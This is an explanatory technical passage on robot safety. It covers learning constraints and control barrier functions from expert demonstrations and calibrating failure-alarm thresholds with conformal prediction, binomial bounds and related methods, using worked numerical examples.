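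In practice, a neural network compares a run with each demonstration and produces fractional counts, and the cautious value replaces φ in the likelihood. The constraint becomes stricter when the user asks for more confidence and can relax when the user adds demonstrations. If a controller trained under the constraint earns too little reward, the user can treat this as a sign that there are too few demonstrations, collect more and try again.

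Subramanian and colleagues tested this on versions of the benchmark tasks with random disturbances. At 70% confidence, the violation rate was below 30% for all five simulated robots except the pendulum. For a walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate was below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and rewards.

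The chosen confidence applies to the learned constraint, not directly to the share of safe runs. If the controller always obeyed that constraint, 70% confidence would keep violations to 30% or less on average over many trainings. But a single training could produce a constraint that is too loose, and every run could then break the true limit. The confidence also depends on how well the beta distribution describes the real uncertainty. The pendulum result is a reason not to treat the chosen level as a guaranteed limit on violations.

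### Drawing a boundary around safe runs

Constraint inference needs the expert's reward. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, do without it, but they need an accurate model of how the robot moves and a record of the expert's action at each state. From these they learn a control barrier function. In the danger-score convention, this is a function b(x) that is negative inside a set of safe states and positive just outside it. The robot stays inside as long as its actions satisfy

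db/dt ≤ −αb

where db/dt is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive constant. With α = 1, a robot at b = −0.5 may let the score rise by at most 0.5 per second, and one at b = −0.1 by at most 0.1 per second. At the boundary, where b = 0, the score may not rise at all. A robot that starts at −0.5 and always uses its full allowance follows b = −0.5e⁻ᵗ, which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. A safety filter can enforce the rule by choosing, at every moment, the permitted action closest to the one the controller wanted.

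To learn b, Robey and colleagues impose three inequalities at data points, each with a positive margin:

- at the expert's states, b ≤ −γ₁
- at points just outside the expert's data, b ≥ γ₂
- at the expert's states, with the expert's own action, db/dt ≤ −αb − γ₃

The third inequality ensures that the robot has at least one safe action at each recorded state, namely the one the expert took. It is easier to satisfy when that action leads away from danger, so the paper recommends demonstrations that show how to move away from the unsafe set as well as how to avoid it.

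No one recorded the unsafe points needed for the second inequality, so the program generates them. It draws a small ball around every expert state, joins the balls into one region and samples points from a thin layer around it. These points count as unsafe only because the expert never went there. In a two-dimensional test, the robot was safe wherever both coordinates were at most 1. The expert's runs formed a ring around the origin, so the learned safe set was also a ring, from about 0.23 to 0.40 units from the centre, and the method wrongly classified the centre as unsafe.

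Robey and colleagues suggest leaving out the artificial points in an enclosed region like this one, because the robot can't get from there to real danger without first crossing the learned safe set.

Sampling a layer gets harder when the region has a complicated shape. Lindemann and colleagues instead relabel the outermost expert states as unsafe. To find them, they list each state's nearest neighbours and pick out the states that appear on the fewest lists. For example, if they list the two nearest neighbours of each of five states equally spaced along a line, each end state appears on only one list. A cut-off of one then relabels the two end states as unsafe and leaves the other three safe. In a simulated lane-keeping task, Lindemann and colleagues chose a cut-off that relabelled 40% of the expert's states as unsafe, even though the expert had driven through all of them safely.

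This relabelling makes the robot more cautious, but it does not show where danger begins. The proof that the learned set is safe requires every ball around the data to lie inside the safe region, so engineers must already know something about that region. When Robey and colleagues simulated two aircraft, they already knew that the aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart, and they took their unsafe points from positions less than 0.55 apart. They used the demonstrations to learn how to keep that distance, not to find out what it should be. The learned functions, including one trained on flights by people playing a web-based game, kept the aircraft apart for every starting position the researchers tried.

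### How many samples the proof needs

The inequalities apply only at the sampled points, and the robot will also pass between them. To extend the result to the whole region, the samples have to be close together and b has to change slowly. Suppose b is at most −γ at every sample, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state x in the region lies within a distance r of some sample xᵢ. Then

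b(x) ≤ b(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −γ + Lr

so b cannot be positive anywhere in the region if r ≤ γ/L. Most of the literature gives safe states positive values, and in that convention the same argument keeps the function at or above γ − Lr.

With L = 2 and γ = 0.2, r can be at most 0.1. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm), each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so covering a unit cube takes 5 samples along each axis. That is 25 samples in two dimensions, 15,625 in six (as in the aircraft problem), and about 2 million (5⁹) in nine. If b could change twice as fast, r would have to be half as large, and nine dimensions would take a billion (10⁹) samples.

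Robey and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth but point out that experts use only a small part of the space, so the samples need to fill only that part. This makes the method more practical but shrinks the region in which the guarantee holds.

The same argument with the signs reversed shows that b is positive throughout the surrounding layer. The argument also works for the third inequality. If the expert's action satisfies that inequality with some margin at a sample, the action is still safe at nearby states, provided that b, its slope and the robot's motion do not change too quickly.

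Larger margins require denser samples. Between a safe sample and an unsafe one, b has to rise by γ₁ + γ₂, so larger margins make the function steeper, and a steeper function needs denser samples. Robey and colleagues leave a buffer by dropping the first inequality for expert states too close to the unsafe points. In their two-dimensional test, the margins were 0.1 and 0.3 and the buffer was about 0.17 wide, which required an average slope of at least 2.4. Their samples were dense enough to allow slopes of up to 6 near the safe points and 9 near the unsafe ones. They checked the conditions at every sample, and all held.

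Such a check is much harder for a neural network, because computing the network's exact L is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) and the simplest upper bound is very loose. Lindemann and colleagues adjust the settings and retrain until the conditions hold well enough, accepting that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice.

They also allow for errors in the model of the robot and in the position estimated from camera images. In their density condition, the error in the position estimate adds to the distance between samples, so a large enough error makes the condition impossible to meet no matter how many demonstrations engineers collect.

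### Using an inferred constraint to label new runs

Treating every unvisited state as unsafe rules out many safe ones. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use constraint inference to work out which states the expert was avoiding. They start with a model of the robot and a reference controller that does the task without regard for safety, for example by heading for the goal even if an obstacle is in the way. The expert follows this controller but departs from it to stay safe.

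Their program trains a constraint function c(x) to be close to +1 at states from its own simulated runs and −1 at states from the expert's runs. It then simulates the robot again, blocking actions the current constraint rules out, and compares the new runs with the expert's. After several rounds, it simulates runs of the reference controller from random starting points and labels a state unsafe if c(x) is at or above a threshold δ. These labels can give a neural barrier function many unsafe examples to train on, even though the expert supplied none.

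The threshold δ sets how much avoidance counts as evidence of danger. Because the program minimises squared errors, the ideal value of c for a region with m visits from simulated runs and n from expert runs is (m − n)/(m + n). This value is 0 when m and n are equal and 1 when the expert never enters the region. With δ = 0.6, a region is classified as unsafe if the simulated runs visit it at least four times as often as the expert does. With δ = 0.3, the required ratio falls to about 1.9. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for a simple point robot and a quadrotor, 0.4 for a car and 0.3 for a pendulum.

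Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal form of constraint inference recovers the whole set of states from which no controller is guaranteed to prevent failure, not just the failures themselves. The proof requires the expert to act with some randomness or to carry out several tasks under the same constraint, as in the extra delivery along the top row of tiles. The result suits barrier functions because a robot outside this set always has some way to stay outside it.

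Yang and Sibai report that in four simulated tasks their method outperformed both Lindemann and colleagues' relabelling of edge states and another method based on demonstrations. Their barrier functions did about as well as ones trained on the same runs with true labels. However, each expert in these tests was a reference controller combined with a known barrier function, so it departed from the reference controller only for safety. A human driver might also slow down for comfort or out of habit. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the expert departs from the reference controller where there is no danger, the learned constraint will be too cautious.

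Outside a simulator, engineers would not have the true labels. They could estimate a given δ's false alarm rate by setting aside some of the expert's runs and counting how many it wrongly rejects. To estimate the miss rate, they would need runs that somebody had judged unsafe.

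## How is a threshold set so that few unsafe runs go unnoticed?

In the shelf example, the engineers have the peak danger scores of 39 unsafe runs. Suppose they want to miss no more than 5% of unsafe runs once the robot is in service. Conformal prediction limits the miss rate on new runs on average, and a binomial confidence bound limits it for one particular threshold. Adjusting the threshold by hand until the counts look good doesn't limit it, and neither does converting the score into a probability and sounding the alarm above some level of risk.

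### Hand tuning

Researchers often choose a threshold by trial and error. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues used the same hand-picked threshold for three filters: one with a thermal camera, one without, and one that ran without a thermal camera but had learned to predict thermal images during training. The wax counted as overheated at a brightness of 0.75 in the thermal image. On average, the filters intervened at 0.70, 0.59 and 0.52 respectively. They differed in caution because the threshold applied to a different score in each filter.

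*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, criticizes manual tuning as arbitrary and specific to each task. Tuning also makes the miss rate look better than it is. If engineers raise the threshold as far as they can without missing any of the 39 unsafe runs, it ends up at the lowest peak. The miss rate on those runs is then zero because the engineers fitted the threshold to them.

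### What a calibrated probability leaves open

A neural network's output of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of failure. Probability calibration adjusts the outputs so that about 80% of the cases rated at 80% really do turn out unsafe. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output ℓ by a positive number T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ/T))

Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. If the network is overconfident, the chosen T is above 1, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%. For example, a raw output of 3 gives a probability of 95% with T = 1 and 82% with T = 2.

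Kim and colleagues used temperature scaling to measure how much a camera image reveals about safety, but they set their pouring threshold by conformal prediction. Other researchers aim to estimate the probability of safety itself. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) gives the example of estimating, from one image, the probability that a racing car will still be on the track five seconds later. In its experiments, well-calibrated probabilities were easier to predict than safe-or-unsafe labels in longer-range forecasts. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, make such forecasts from sequences of images and add a calibration step, because errors build up over a long forecast and distort the estimated risk.

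Even perfectly calibrated probabilities do not limit the miss rate. Suppose a score gives 100 runs a 60% chance of becoming unsafe and another 900 runs a 2% chance. Then 60 runs in the small group and 18 in the large one become unsafe. An alarm set at 10% goes off only for the small group, so it misses 18 of the 78 unsafe runs, or 23%, even though each run without an alarm had only a 2% chance of becoming unsafe.

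Calibration compares a predicted probability with the share of runs given that probability that turn out unsafe, whereas the miss rate is the share of unsafe runs that score below the threshold. Engineers can calculate the miss rate from the probabilities if they also know how often each one occurs, but small errors in the probabilities can then change the result a lot. If the large group's true risk were 4% instead of 2%, the alarm would miss 36 of 96 unsafe runs, or 37.5%. An uninformative score can also be perfectly calibrated. A program that gave every shelf run a 19.5% chance of being unsafe would be right on average, since 39 of the 200 runs were unsafe, but an alarm set at 20% would never go off.

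Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a method that sets the threshold by rank raises the same alarms with or without it.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction assumes that the unsafe calibration runs and the next unsafe run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of these runs is equally probable. Independent runs of the same controller under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. The danger score must be built from data other than the calibration runs, as in the shelf example, although Feldman and colleagues have a way to use the same unsafe examples both to build the score and to set the threshold.

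Sort the peaks of the N unsafe calibration runs from lowest to highest, r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_N, and set the threshold at the j-th lowest, h = r_j. Now add the peak of the next unsafe run to the list. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes it equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places. The alarm fails to go off only if the new peak is below r_j, which means that it landed in one of the lowest j places. So

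P(miss) = j / (N + 1)

To keep this at or below a tolerated miss rate ε, choose

j = ⌊ε(N + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only reduce the chance of a miss, because a run that peaks exactly at the threshold sets off the alarm. The argument makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores or how good they are.

With 39 unsafe runs (N = 39) and a target miss rate of 5% (ε = 0.05), ε(N + 1) is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest peak. This threshold misses one of the 39 recorded runs, or 2.6%, but the chance of missing the next unsafe run is 2/40, or 5%. Setting the threshold at the lowest peak reduces that chance to 1/40, or 2.5%, which is the strictest target that a threshold set from 39 runs can meet. For a stricter target, j is zero and only an alarm that always goes off is sufficient. A 1% target would need at least 99 unsafe runs.

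In the small table of shelf runs, a threshold of 0.42 catches all four unsafe runs, but the next unsafe run can have up to a one-in-five chance of peaking below it.

Using N + 1 instead of N matters in small samples. With 20 unsafe runs and a 5% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the lowest peak, where the chance of a miss is 1/21, or 4.8%. Using N would let one of the 20 runs go unnoticed and set the threshold at the second-lowest peak, where the chance is 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG*, which calibrates on successful runs, leaves out this correction, so it describes its error level as approximate.

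Some of the difficulty with small samples is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the order of the scores and keeps the miss rate at or below ε, its false alarm rate must be at least 1 − (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of unsafe runs. With nine unsafe runs and a target miss rate of 5%, at least half of all safe runs would set off the alarm, however good the score.

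The conformal rule does not use the safe runs. The engineers can estimate the false alarm rate afterwards as the fraction of the 161 safe runs that reach the threshold.

### The rate that one threshold delivers

The 5% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future runs. The engineers calibrate only once, and their threshold has a fixed true miss rate m, which may be above or below 5%.

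For m to exceed 10%, the threshold must lie above the point that separates the lowest 10% of all unsafe peaks from the rest. That happens when fewer than two of the 39 calibration peaks fall in the lowest 10%. If the runs are independent and the scores continuous, each peak has a 10% chance of falling there, so

P(m > 0.10) = 0.9³⁹ + 39 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.016 + 0.071 ≈ 0.09

The same calculation gives a 41% chance that m is above 5%. If many teams followed this procedure with 39 unsafe runs each, about two in five would set a threshold that misses more than the intended 5% of unsafe runs.

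More generally, m follows a beta distribution with parameters j and N + 1 − j. In the shelf example these are 2 and 38, which gives a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that only the ranks of the scores matter, so when there are no ties the scores can be treated as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With ties, the beta distribution gives a conservative bound. The formula is older than conformal prediction, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects it to statistical tolerance regions, citing Tukey's 1947 work.

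Each threshold below has an expected miss rate of 5%:

| Unsafe calibration runs | Threshold at | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest peak | 14% |
| 39 | Second-lowest | 9% |
| 99 | Fifth-lowest | 2.5% |
| 199 | Tenth-lowest | 0.4% |

Additional runs leave the average at 5% but make a very bad threshold less likely.

A small test after calibration may not show whether a threshold is bad. Kim and colleagues calibrated their pouring filters on 50 spills, and 7 of 50 full-bottle pours (14%) later went ahead. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 27%, so the filter could be meeting its 12% target or missing twice as many spills as intended.

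### Asking for 95% confidence

Engineers who want to limit the true miss rate of their own threshold can use the binomial calculation to choose the number of runs. Suppose they put the threshold at the lowest of N unsafe peaks. The miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of the N peaks fell in the lowest 5%, which has a probability of 0.95ᴺ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

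N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The engineers therefore need at least 59 unsafe runs to be 95% confident that a threshold set at the lowest peak misses at most 5% of unsafe runs. With 39 runs, they can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is at most 7.4%. Using the second-lowest peak would cause fewer false alarms, but they would need 93 runs for the same 5% limit.

Engineers should choose the rank and a single danger score before looking at how the runs score. If they calibrate several danger scores on the same unsafe runs and keep the one with the fewest false alarms, they may select one whose threshold came out too high by chance.

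Luo and colleagues argue that high-confidence guarantees need a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for conformal prediction. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed rate can stray from the true one, which would require about 600 unsafe runs for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The exact binomial calculation needs only 59 when the threshold misses none of them. Conformal prediction needs 19 for a 5% target, so the stronger guarantee requires about three times as many unsafe runs, a smaller gap than their comparison suggests.

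These calculations require calibration runs that are separate from the training data, as in split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) also describes a guarantee for a single calibration set, based on Hoeffding's inequality, and notes that no comparable finite-sample result was then known for other forms of conformal prediction.

### Limiting misses and false alarms together

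A threshold that meets the miss target may cause too many false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use the Learn-then-Test method to limit both misses and false alarms. The user sets a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the alarm must catch before or as they happen. The program tests candidate thresholds on labelled runs and keeps those it can certify as meeting both targets with 90% confidence. It then picks the one that catches the most failures in time. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

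They tried this with 14 separately trained detectors for simulated manipulation tasks. The program found no acceptable threshold for 4 to 7 of them, depending on the targets. Whenever it returned a threshold, both rates met their targets on new runs of familiar tasks. A conformal method that limited only false alarms always returned a threshold, but met its false alarm target for just 57–71% of the detectors.

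Podolinsky and colleagues take this as a sign that one-sided calibration can give a false sense of safety. But part of the difference comes from what each method guarantees. A conformal threshold meets its target miss rate on average, so the miss rate should often be somewhat over the target in individual cases. In the shelf example, only 59% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate of 5% or less. The refusals are a more distinctive advantage, because engineers learn from them before deployment that the score or the data cannot support what they want.

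Limits on both rates also make it possible to say what an alarm means. Let π be the share of runs that become unsafe, β the minimum share of unsafe runs caught and α the maximum false alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

P(unsafe | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With the shelf robot's π of 19.5%, β = 95% and α = 15%, at least 61% of alarms are genuine. If the controller improves until only one run in a hundred becomes unsafe, that guaranteed minimum falls to 6% at the same error rates. An operator who must answer sixteen alarms for each real danger may start to ignore them, even though the threshold still meets its specified error rates.

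| Method | What it controls | Unsafe runs needed for a 5% miss target |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tuning | Errors on the runs used for tuning | No number gives a guarantee |
| Temperature scaling | Agreement between predicted and actual risk | No number gives a guarantee |
| Conformal prediction | Expected miss rate | 19 |
| Binomial bound | Miss rate of one threshold, with 95% confidence | 59 |
| Learn-then-Test | Misses and false alarms together, with a chosen confidence | Depends on how well the score separates the runs |

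If a company will install the same threshold on many robots and has enough unsafe runs, the binomial bound is the better choice, because an unlucky calibration would affect every robot. Conformal prediction is more useful when unsafe runs are scarce and a limit on the average miss rate is acceptable.

### Warnings for drivers and grippers

Earlier robotics research mostly used conformal prediction to limit false alarms or to predict where other vehicles might go. Feldman and colleagues single out Luo and colleagues' work for instead using unsafe examples to calibrate the miss rate. Luo and colleagues asked whether 30 such examples could be enough to guarantee a 5% miss rate. A high-confidence guarantee is impossible with so few, because a system with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 30 about one time in five. Conformal prediction can still guarantee a 5% miss rate on average across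 possible sets of 30 examples.

The driver warning system uses Trajectron++, a program that predicts how nearby road users will move. The danger score rises as the predicted distance to another road user shrinks, with extra weight on anything in the car's direction of travel. A situation is labelled unsafe if the actual distance, measured in the same way from recorded positions, falls below a set limit, so the labels don't depend on an observer's judgement.

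The researchers tested the method on two collections of recorded driving. NuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft collection has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Road users in the same scene affect each other, so they drew one trajectory at random from each scene to make the examples exchangeable. This left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. They shuffled the calibration and test data 100 times and averaged the results. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound throughout, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

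That bound is slightly looser than the one derived above because Luo and colleagues round the rank up instead of down, which makes their limit ε + 1/(N + 1). They compensate by entering a smaller ε. For the 39 shelf runs and a 5% target, they would enter 2.5% and set the threshold at the lowest peak, although the second-lowest would also meet the target.

Removing safe examples from the calibration data made danger look more common than it was, but hardly changed the results, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples. This is a practical advantage over calibrated probabilities, which become inaccurate when the frequency of danger changes. Engineers can therefore deliberately collect more unsafe situations, provided that these resemble the ones the robot will meet.

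For the grasping experiment, Luo and colleagues used a neural network that scores how likely a gripper is to pick up an object and carry it successfully. The data came from DexNet, a collection of simulated grasps, and every failed grasp counted as unsafe. With the target miss rate ε set to 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% of failures and false alarms fell to 4%. When they replaced the network's score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the target, but 90% to 95% of successful grasps triggered false alarms. Random scores are unrelated to whether a grasp succeeds, so a threshold that lets through 5% of failures also lets through only about 5% of successes.

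The spread across the 100 shuffles matters more than the averages. In the Lyft data with ε at 6%, the variance of the miss rate was 0.0014, which Luo and colleagues call very low. That is a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. The beta distribution predicts a similar spread for about 50 unsafe examples. The result supports their claim that the warnings did not all fail together, but it also means that a single calibration could easily give a miss rate of 9% instead of 6%.

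Luo and colleagues consider who can rely on such a guarantee. Most drivers will face a collision at most once, so they care about the chance that the warning fails on that occasion. A company with a large fleet may see many failures at once if the dangerous situations are related, for example because they arise in the same kind of traffic. The conformal guarantee applies to each situation separately and does not rule this out.

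### How close to a picture of failure

A threshold can also set the size of a forbidden region. In AnySafe, the system by Agrawal and colleagues, the user shows the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in one corner of a table. The danger score is the similarity between the robot's current latent state and that of the picture. It ranges from −1 to 1, and any state that scores at or above the threshold counts as failure. A lower threshold keeps the robot further from the pictured outcome.

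Two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety, so Agrawal and colleagues first train a small network, the failure projector, to extract the relevant features from the latent states. They train it on pairs of images labelled with how closely the positions of the robot or the objects match between the two. They then calibrate the threshold on other pairs that count as similar, using the same conformal rule with similar pairs in place of unsafe runs. If the threshold is the j-th lowest similarity among N such pairs, the chance of failing to recognise a new similar pair is at most j/(N + 1).

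In a simulation, a car moved at constant speed around a three-metre square, and the user's picture showed the car at the place to avoid. The researchers labelled 3,000 images with the car's position and treated two images as similar if the positions were within 0.5 metres of each other. They set the tolerated miss rate at 0.5%, which requires at least 199 similar pairs. The 3,000 images can form about 4.5 million pairs, but pairs that share an image are not independent, so the number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence.

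Measured against the exact answer for 50 different pictures, AnySafe's filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) of 94.2%. A filter trained for one fixed region in the centre reached 96.5% on that region, so AnySafe's flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. Without the failure projector, AnySafe's balanced accuracy dropped to 75.5%.

The fallback controller then drove the car from 250 starting points where it was possible to avoid the forbidden region. It succeeded from 92.4% of them, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter. Its 7.6% failure rate is far above the 0.5% target used in calibration, because that target covers only the recognition of similar images, not the value function or the fallback controller's driving.

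To check whether the labels control the size of the forbidden region, the researchers calibrated the same filter with three definitions of "similar":

| Images count as similar within | Average closest approach | Starts without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 92.4% |

The car kept further away as the definition widened, which is what the user would want. Agrawal and colleagues say it stayed beyond the chosen radius plus a margin of 0.1, but the average closest approach exceeded the radius by only 0.07 to 0.08 metres. The averages also don't show the runs in which the car entered the forbidden region.

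A person remotely controlled a real robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush while AnySafe filtered the commands. The researchers trained the projector on 300 labelled runs and calibrated the threshold on pairs drawn from 4,000 labelled images, tolerating a 10% miss rate. They recorded 30 sweeps that pushed the chocolates close to a forbidden area, then replayed the commands with the filter on. They reported that fewer than 2% of the states came closer to the pictured failure than the threshold allowed.

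Three fixed filters, each trained for one area of the table, did worse when the user's picture matched none of those areas. In one replayed sweep, the picture showed an area between two of those areas, and only AnySafe flagged the danger. In another test with 15 recorded sweeps, lowering the tolerated miss rate from 10% to 1% made AnySafe step in earlier and keep the chocolates further from the forbidden area.

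The user can change the picture without retraining the filter, but the calibration labels still determine what counts as "similar". In the sweeping task, those labels came from the positions of the chocolates in the image. To use a picture of a spilled drink, the user would need a projector and a calibration set built around spills. Agrawal and colleagues claim success only for pictures like those in the world model's training data.

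## What can be done when only a few unsafe examples exist?

The engineers with the shelf robot could use all 39 unsafe runs to set the threshold because they had already learned the danger score from other data. Luo and colleagues also began with a ready-made score. Without one, the engineers would have to divide the 39 runs between learning the score and setting the threshold. If they used 20 runs to learn the score, the lowest miss target the remaining 19 could support would be 5%, compared with 2.5% for all 39.

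*Root-finding Approaches for Computing Conformal Prediction Set* (2021) points out that when data are split between training and calibration, a small calibration set gives highly variable scores, while a small training set gives a poorly fitted model. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) cites advice to keep about 15–30% of the data for calibration. With 25 unsafe runs, that would be four to seven runs. The strictest miss target they could support would be 20% with four runs and 12.5% with seven.

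Feldman and colleagues use the same unsafe examples for both jobs instead of splitting them. They can prove that this reuse does no harm because their danger score is so simple.

### A radius around each error state

The program stores the error state of each unsafe run. Later, the system flags any state within a distance r of a stored error state. In the danger-score convention, the score is the negative of the distance to the nearest stored error state, and the threshold is −r.

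To choose r, the program measures the distance αᵢ from each of the N error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. It sorts these distances from shortest to longest and sets r to the k-th shortest, where

k = ⌈(1 − ε)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the conformal rule from the shelf example, with the ranks counted from the other end because a short distance means more danger.

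Suppose a robot drives across a line painted on a factory floor, and its state is where it crosses, measured in metres along the line. An observer has judged five crossings unsafe, at 10, 11, 13, 16 and 24 metres. Their distances to their nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 metres. For a target miss rate of one in three, k is 4 and r is 3 metres, so the system flags crossings from 7 to 19 metres and from 21 to 27. For a target of one in six, the strictest that five examples allow, r rises to 8 metres solely because of the isolated crossing at 24, and the system flags everything from 2 to 32 metres.

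### Why no examples need to be held out

This procedure seems at first to break the rules, because its distances are not exchangeable. The program compares each stored error state with the four others, but it will compare a new one with all five.

For the proof, we treat the new error state as known and add it to the N stored ones. We then measure how far each of the N + 1 states is from its nearest neighbour. These distances all come from the same procedure, so the new state's distance is equally likely to take any rank. The probability that it is at most the k-th shortest of the other N distances is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

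The engineers have to set r from the distances αᵢ, which are calculated without the new state. Adding a state cannot increase the distance from a stored state to its nearest neighbour, so the distances αᵢ are at least as long as those in the imagined calculation, and r is at least as large. The system therefore flags every new error state that the imagined calculation would flag, and perhaps a few more.

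If the new unsafe crossing is at 14 metres, for example, the nearest-neighbour distance falls from 2 metres to 1 for the crossing at 13 metres, and from 3 metres to 2 for the crossing at 16 metres. The imagined calculation would give a radius of 2 metres, while the engineers use 3.

It is also possible to check the guarantee by counting. If the six crossings are exchangeable, any of them could equally well have come last. The table takes each in turn as the new one and calculates r from the other five:

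| New unsafe crossing | r from the other five | Distance to the nearest of them | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 m | 1 m | Yes |
| 11 m | 3 m | 1 m | Yes |
| 13 m | 2 m | 1 m | Yes |
| 14 m | 3 m | 1 m | Yes |
| 16 m | 1 m | 2 m | No |
| 24 m | 1 m | 8 m | No |

The system misses two of the six, exactly the one in three that the engineers tolerated.

The method is a shortcut for full conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the full version uses all the data for both training and calibration but refits the model for every possible new value. With nearest neighbours, the program calculates r once, before the robot starts, whereas with a more elaborate model and 25 error states it would have to fit 26 models for each new state the robot reached.

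The shortcut works because an extra error state can only shorten the stored distances. With other models, an extra example might raise or lower the scores. The jackknife, a general method that also leaves out one example at a time, has no comparable guarantee without further assumptions, according to the review *Conformal Prediction*.

Feldman and colleagues also prove that the method is not much more cautious than it needs to be. If no two pairs of error states are exactly the same distance apart, the average miss rate is at least ε − 2/(N + 1). With 30 error states and a 10% target, it therefore lies between 3.5% and 10%. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of this size, and the average miss rate fell within this range.

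Reusing the data means losing the stronger guarantee, which applies to a particular threshold. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* shows that full conformal prediction cannot provide that guarantee without extra assumptions. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) examines one such assumption, that a small change in the data hardly changes the model. The calculation that gave a requirement of 59 unsafe runs does not apply to this method. In Feldman and colleagues' artificial data, the miss rates of individual thresholds mostly stayed near the target, but this is only one example. A team with several hundred unsafe runs would do better to hold some out and get the stronger guarantee.

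### Subtracting the distance to safe states

So far the method has not used the safe runs. Suppose the robot crossed the line at 8, 19, 21 and 30 metres in four of them. With r = 3, the system would flag the first three points, even though the observer saw nothing wrong there.

Feldman and colleagues' other score compares the two kinds of example. In the danger-score convention, it is

s(x) = (distance to the nearest safe state)² − (distance to the nearest error state)²

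A state scores high if it is close to a recorded failure and far from anything the robot has done safely. To calibrate the score, the program again compares each error state with the other error states, and with all the safe ones:

| Unsafe crossing | Nearest safe state | Nearest other error state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 m | 1 m | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 11 m | 3 m | 1 m | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 13 m | 5 m | 2 m | 25 − 4 = 21 |
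| 16 m | 3 m | 3 m | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| 24 m | 3 m | 8 m | 9 − 64 = −55 |

For a target of one in three, the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0. The system now flags a crossing if it is at least as close to an error state as to a safe one. The flagged ranges are 9 to 17.5 metres and 22.5 to 27 metres, which total 13 metres instead of 18 and contain none of the four safe crossings. The guaranteed miss rate has not changed.

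The earlier proof still applies because the distance to the nearest safe state does not depend on which error states are compared. An extra error state can therefore only raise the scores of the stored ones. Feldman and colleagues justify the formula as a rough version of a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more common a state is among failures than among safe runs. A radius around the error states does not account for how common a state is among safe runs, so it tends to include states the robot often visits without trouble.

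The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, as long as the engineers don't use the error states to choose it. A poor measure causes false alarms. A drone's state, for instance, may combine metres, radians and metres per second. Switching from metres to centimetres would make position outweigh everything else and could change which recorded state counts as nearest.

### From one state to a whole run

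During a run, the system checks the state again and again, and successive states are far from independent. Feldman and colleagues get round this by looking only at the last state of each unsafe run. The observer stops a run as soon as it becomes unsafe, so its last state is an error state, and the conformal rule limits the chance that the system fails to flag it. A run without any alarm had no alarm at its last state either. Therefore

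P(no alarm during the run | the run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε

The earlier states can only add chances to catch the failure, but they also add chances for a false alarm, which the proof does not limit.

The inequality doesn't guarantee much warning, because an alarm counts even if it goes off at the moment the observer would have stopped the run. To get earlier warnings, observers can stop runs sooner, or the engineers can store the state from several steps before the failure.

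Most users will care less about the miss rate than about how often the robot fails without warning. If β is the share of the controller's runs that become unsafe, then

P(the run becomes unsafe without an alarm) ≤ εβ

For the shelf robot, β is about 39/200, or 19.5%, so a miss target ε of 5% keeps unwarned failures to about 1% of runs. To keep unwarned failures at or below a chosen share η of all runs, the engineers set ε ≤ η/β. For a drone that crashes in 52% of its flights, limiting unwarned crashes to 1% of flights requires ε to be at most about 1.9%, which takes at least 51 error states.

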